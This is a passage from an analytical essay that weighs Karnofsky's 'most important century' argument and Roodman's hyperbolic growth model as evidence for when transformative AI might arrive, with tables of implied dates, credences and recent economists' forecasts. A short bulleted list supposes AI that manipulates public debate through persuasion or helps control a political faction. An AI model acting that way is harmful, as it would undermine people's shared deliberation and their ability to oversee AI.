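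Those are high odds for any one century. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a random century's chance of being the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky replies that civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and people are already exploring space. He thinks a 10% chance of a galactic civilisation within the next 100 centuries is reasonable, which makes the odds about 1 in 1,000 per century. His estimate for this century is still 150 to 300 times higher.

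The history of growth can close part of this gap. If the change is most likely to come while growth is as fast as it is now, it has about 80 centuries to happen in, and each century has a chance of about 1 in 80. That is still 12 to 24 times lower than his estimate, so the rest of the gap has to be closed by evidence about AI.

### Does the present only look special?

Karnofsky supports his view of the present with several observations. Growth has been fastest in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and the economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery* starts in 4 million BCE, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. The first programmable computers are less than a century old.

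Someone who has already decided that the present is special can easily find measures like these. Most of them are also consequences of the industrial revolution, so they amount to one piece of evidence, not four. Karnofsky concedes that reference books may favour recent times, though he thinks the overall picture is right. If growth continues at 2% a year, the economy will grow about 50-fold every 200 years, so people in every later century could also say that the last two centuries outdid all earlier ones.

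Someone in 1900 could have made the same case. World growth was then about 1.4% a year, the fastest on record, and at that rate the galaxy would have run out of atoms in about 11,500 years. They would have been right to expect faster growth, but humans did not lose control of the world in the twentieth century.

Karnofsky replies that some people presumably will live in the most important century, so we should distrust any reasoning that would reliably lead those people to conclude that they don't. This is a good answer to someone who rejects the idea outright. But reasoning that lets people in every century since 1800 conclude that theirs is the most important would mislead far more people. The measures justify taking the possibility seriously, but only specific evidence about AI can distinguish this century from the next.

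He also accepts that the discussion of these ideas is small and insular, and says some risk of self-delusion is worth taking when the stakes are this high. Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review several of the reports he relies on. As of 2021 it had not done this for Roodman's report, although economists had reviewed Davidson's, which uses much of the same analysis.

Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, doubts a later step in the argument. He thinks AI might reach a level that would have looked like magic to earlier generations, yet people might still be able to adapt to it, much as they did to the industrial revolution. If he is right, transformative AI could arrive this century without making it the most important one, because more revolutions of the same size might follow before anything settles the long-run future.

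### Later statements

Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. His wife is its president and a co-founder, which gives him a large financial stake in its success. This is a reason to be cautious about his AI forecasts, though anyone can check his growth arithmetic.

Karnofsky still uses the idea behind the Duplicator. In July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that even a few months with roughly human-level AI could yield "millions of person-years" of work, including research on making AI safe. Doing a million person-years of work in three months would take the equivalent of 4 million full-time workers. AI companies could reach that number if they could use a few percent of the world's 2023 computing capacity, based on Erdil and Besiroglu's upper estimate of that capacity.

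## How does an explosion date translate into a date for transformative AI?

Karnofsky took his AI dates mainly from forecasts about AI, but one can also read a date off the growth curve. The forum post *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* does this by taking a ruler to a graph of Roodman's simulated futures. It uses Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI, which is software that would speed up world growth tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable. World output would then more than double within four years. On Roodman's median path, output doubles between 2037 and 2040, when it is about ten times its 2019 level. This puts the median date for transformative AI at about 2037, with a 20% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2027.

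Small choices change these dates. For example, without its random shocks, Roodman's curve has its first four-year doubling between 2034 and 2038, which would put transformative AI three years earlier. The writer advises against using the result as a forecast and offers it as a reply to people who say that transformative AI would break with all historical trends.

The calculations behind these dates don't involve AI. Roodman fits four constants to the GWP series: the pace of reinvestment, the scale effect, the rate at which the economy's productive capacity wears out, and the size of the random shocks. If nobody had ever built a computer but GWP had followed the same path up to 2019, his median explosion date would still be 2047.

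Getting from 2047 to a date for AI therefore takes three more claims:

- The old pattern of acceleration will resume, and on the curve's schedule.
- AI will be the cause.
- A known interval will separate the arrival of capable AI from the growth that it produces.

### Will the old pattern resume on schedule?

The growth curve can date the next acceleration only if the process that caused the earlier ones is still running. If falling birth rates stopped that process, the curve can't show when AI will restart it.

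The explosion date is most meaningful if the process never stopped, but AI is then least needed to explain faster growth. If the shortfall since 1960 is only bad luck, growth should speed up through the ordinary effects of a larger economy.

### Could growth explode without AI?

If growth did reach 30% a year, AI would be the obvious explanation. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, by the same writer as the ruler calculation, finds that space mining, fusion power and 3D printing are each unlikely to speed up world growth within twenty years. Better robots might speed it up, but they would depend on advances in AI, such as machine vision and control of movement.

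Catch-up growth can't produce an explosion either. Emerging and developing economies produce about 60% of world output. If all of them grew by 10% a year while the rich countries grew by 2%, the world would grow by 6.8%. A return to large families would be slower still, since children take about twenty years to become workers. World growth of 5% or 6% could come from such causes and would be weak evidence about AI, but growth above 10% would need something new.

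That something might be a technology nobody has thought of yet, so the link to AI is strong but not certain. The link also holds only if the next big change is a boom, and explosive growth can end in collapse. Roodman ran a version of his simulated economy, which has no AI in it, where sunlight slowly replenishes natural resources and production uses them up. Output took off about a thousand years earlier than without these changes, then fell to zero as the resources ran out. He hopes that this is unrealistic, partly because the people in the model never change their behaviour as resources run out.

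### Could AI transform the world without an explosion?

The opposite case, transformative AI without a growth explosion, is a bigger problem for anyone using growth to date AI. Whether it is possible depends largely on the definition. In his report, Davidson describes Cotra's transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year, which makes an explosion automatic. Cotra's own definition is looser, because it is based on what growth would be if people used the software wherever it was profitable. If governments banned such software, it would still count as transformative even though GWP hardly moved. If transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, growth is only one of the things that could change.

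*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* compares predicting AI from GDP to predicting the use of fossil fuels by extending a chart of global temperatures, since in both cases the forecaster starts from the effect. It also describes several ways in which AI could settle the future before growth picks up:

- An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but one copy might be enough to advise, or control, a political faction.
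- Rival superpowers might keep their best systems secret, so the rest of the economy never gets to use them.
- AI that is very good at persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people can no longer agree on how to control AI.

The post's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans, but GWP growth did not pick up much until about 1850. The conquests show that power can shift enormously without a visible change in world output. But they are a single example, picked to make the point, and the writer admits that the analogy is far from perfect and that growth might just as well speed up first.

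Historians usually date the start of the industrial revolution, the event that defines "transformative", to around 1760, yet gross world product grew by only 0.31% a year between 1500 and 1820. Someone who relied on world growth to detect the industrial revolution would have noticed it several generations late.

### Working back from the growth rate

If the pattern resumes and AI is the cause, the rule for the years left gives the date when growth would pass any given rate. The table lists these dates for three curves. The first two are Roodman's fits, one using decade-by-decade data after 1950 and the other using yearly data. The third keeps his B of 0.55 but starts from the 3.1% growth forecast for 2026.

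| World growth per year | Explosion in 2047 (B = 0.55) | Explosion in 2073 (B = 0.43) | Explosion in 2085 (B = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2011 | 2026 | 2049 |
| 10% | 2029 | 2050 | 2067 |
| 20% | 2038 | 2061 | 2076 |
| 30% | 2041 | 2065 | 2079 |

Transformative AI would have to arrive before the explosion date, because a technology affects growth only after people put it to use. Companies have to reorganise around it, and someone has to build the power stations, data centres and robot factories it needs. Roodman notes that his curve leaves out the time it takes to adopt innovations.

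Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey in which several economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, even after they were in wide use. Personal computers went on sale in the 1970s, but the productivity boom associated with information technology came in the late 1990s, adding about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

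The next table subtracts delays of different lengths from the dates on the 2047 curve.

| Delay between capable AI and growth | AI date implied by 10% growth in 2029 | AI date implied by 30% growth in 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2029 | 2041 |
| 5 years | 2024 | 2036 |
| 10 years | 2019 | 2031 |
| 20 years | 2009 | 2021 |

With a twenty-year delay, like that for personal computers, AI capable of producing 30% growth would have had to exist by 2021. It did not, so either AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies or the 2047 curve is wrong. AI could well spread faster, because it runs on computers and networks people already have, and because a system that does a whole job requires less reorganisation of work than a tool does. But these advantages apply more to office work than to farms, factories and building sites.

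World growth of 10% in 2029 looks out of reach. The IMF expects 3.4% in 2027, so the rate would have to nearly triple in two years.

Delays also affect how much we can infer from slow growth today. Karnofsky thought that growth in the richest countries should already be rising if AI were about to transform everything. That inference is fair if AI systems improve slowly and companies adopt them quickly. If adoption takes several years while research speeds up, much better systems could exist before the first ones have affected GDP. *Against GDP* describes a case in which world growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period of 30% growth in between. Slow growth is good evidence against the smooth curve, but weaker evidence against transformative AI arriving early.

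### A direction without a calendar

The shortfall since 1960 has moved the explosion date later by decades, and the size of the delay depends on how a forecaster allows for the shortfall. The three curves in the first table use the same theory of growth and nearly the same data, but their dates for 30% growth range from 2041 to 2079. Starting from 2% growth, the rate for income per person in the richest countries, would move the date to about 2111.

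The ruler post compares the retreating date to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away. Its writer would therefore move the median for transformative AI well beyond 2037 and widen the range on both sides. For decades, growth has been slower than the model predicts, but at other times it has been faster, and the writer expects another fast period around the arrival of transformative AI. In most years the predicted date would move back again, but every year there would be some chance of a sudden change. This fits the record better than a fixed date does, but it requires an estimate of the yearly chance, which the curve doesn't supply.

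### How much the weight matters

A forecaster who is unsure which growth model is right can assign a probability to each. For example, she might give the hyperbolic model 10%, 25% or 50%, and steady growth the rest.

She then needs the chance of explosive growth on each view. Roodman gives a 95% range for the explosion of 16 years either side of 2047, and the simulated futures in the ruler post have about the same spread. Explosive growth begins about six years before the explosion, so it begins by 2050 only if the explosion comes by about 2056. Under the model, the chance of that is about 85%, and explosive growth by 2100 is almost certain. On the steady-growth view, the chance of explosive growth is close to zero. The answers in the survey of economists that Davidson used fitted bell curves, which would put the chance far below 1%.

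The table multiplies these chances by the credence. The last two columns use the curve that starts from today's growth and explodes in 2085. If its spread is larger in proportion to the years left, the chance of explosive growth is about 4% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.

| Credence in the hyperbolic model | By 2050, 2047 curve | By 2100, 2047 curve | By 2050, 2085 curve | By 2100, 2085 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
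| 10% | 9% | 10% | under 1% | 9% |
| 25% | 21% | 25% | 1% | 23% |
| 50% | 43% | 50% | 2% | 45% |

The chance of transformative AI by 2100 is almost the same as the credence she started with. Moving the explosion date by 38 years changes that chance by at most 5 percentage points, while raising the credence from 10% to 50% multiplies it by five. The chance by 2050 depends more on the choice of curve than on the credence.

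The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight the hyperbolic model deserves. Based on the two trends alone, before any theory, Davidson would give some weight to each. He leans towards steady growth for the near future because its data are newer and better, and gives explosive growth more weight over longer horizons because it draws on a much longer record.

Recent growth is a reason to put less weight on the hyperbolic model. The 2047 curve implied average growth of 7.6% a year from 2019 to 2025, with a typical error of about 4 points from random shocks. Suppose a steady-growth forecast was 3%, with a typical error of 1 point. Actual growth was 3.0%, which was about eight times as likely under the steady forecast. A forecaster who gave the hyperbolic model 50% in 2019 should then give it about 11% now, and one who gave it 25% should give it about 4%. This test is harsh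 on the hyperbolic model because six years that include a pandemic are a short sample and the steady forecast happened to be exactly right. The update applies only to the 2047 curve, because a hyperbolic curve that starts from today's growth rate passes the same test easily.

None of these figures is a probability of transformative AI. If we give the 2047 curve a credence of 25% and assume a 90% chance that AI would be the cause of an explosion, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 through an explosion is about 22.5%. The steady-growth view, which has the other 75%, doesn't rule out transformative AI, because AI could change the world without explosive growth. If the chance of that is 30%, it adds another 0.75 × 0.30, or 22.5%. The total is about 45%, and half of it comes from a judgement about AI that is not based on the history of growth.

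### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between the growth estimate and a forecast based on AI progress justifies more confidence only if the two rest on different evidence.

Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that transformative AI will arrive by some date, and the evidence from AI progress is twice as likely if it will arrive by then as if it won't. Her probability rises to 67%. If the growth record is also twice as likely in that case, and is independent of the AI evidence, her probability rises again to 80%. But if she had already used the growth record to reach 67%, she should stay there, because updating on it again would count the same evidence twice.

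The two kinds of forecast overlap. Karnofsky's odds already take growth history into account, and Davidson's estimate of the chance of explosive growth starts from AI forecasts, so it can't confirm them. The overlap can also make people too sceptical. Slow growth since 2019 lowers credence in the hyperbolic model, and it is also one of Karnofsky's reasons for doubting early AI dates. A forecaster who lowers both estimates because of that slow growth and then combines them counts the same evidence twice.

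The safest method is to use growth history only to judge how surprising a large acceleration would be, and to estimate the date from evidence about AI.

### What forecasters expected in 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts of growth are far below the hyperbolic curve. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, people working on AI in industry and policy, members of the public, and "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments or on the prediction platform Good Judgment Open. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The median forecast in every group was that American GDP would grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in most official and private forecasts. Yet the average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61%, and the chance of rapid progress, meaning AI that surpasses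 people at most mental and physical tasks, at 14%.

Even in the rapid case, the economists' median forecast for American growth was 3.5% a year, with an 80% range from 1% to 7% for 2050. American growth last averaged more than 3.5% over a ten-year period from 1992 to 2001, so the economists expect something like a long version of that boom. On the 2047 curve, the world economy would be growing by 30% a year long before 2050. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve. The main dispute is therefore about the step from AI to growth, which the growth curve assumes.

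These economists relied mostly on recent growth history. They cited past growth rates and the slow spread of earlier technologies, and some doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth above 10% because none ever had. In 1700, the same argument would have ruled out 2% growth. This argument is a reasonable starting point for forecasting the next ten years but a weak one for 2100, when machines might do work that no earlier technology could.

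Most other published estimates fall in the same range. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek estimated 2.8 points (Cunningham, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, 2025). A simulation by RAND, a research organisation, compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth is 3.8 points higher on average in the second world, and the median difference is 2.6 points. RAND calls this an upper bound because the simulation assumes that people make such systems safe and deploy them. The simulation is based on growth theory and doesn't extend the long historical record.

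Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, describe three scenarios up to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year, which is faster than the 2047 curve implies for that year. The researchers assign no probabilities to the scenarios, which follow from assumptions about how quickly AI takes over tasks.

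Forecasts of when AI will arrive look closer to Roodman's date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms most top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will exist before 2100. Assuming it will, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

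The match with Roodman's 2047 is a coincidence. His date is for infinite output, and capable AI would have to arrive years earlier to cause it. The superforecasters' date is for the AI itself and assumes that it arrives by 2100. With an 80% chance of arrival by 2100, a median of 2050 means about a 40% chance of arrival by 2050. The survey question is also about what AI can do, so someone could expect such AI in 2047 and still expect the economy to grow by 3% that year.
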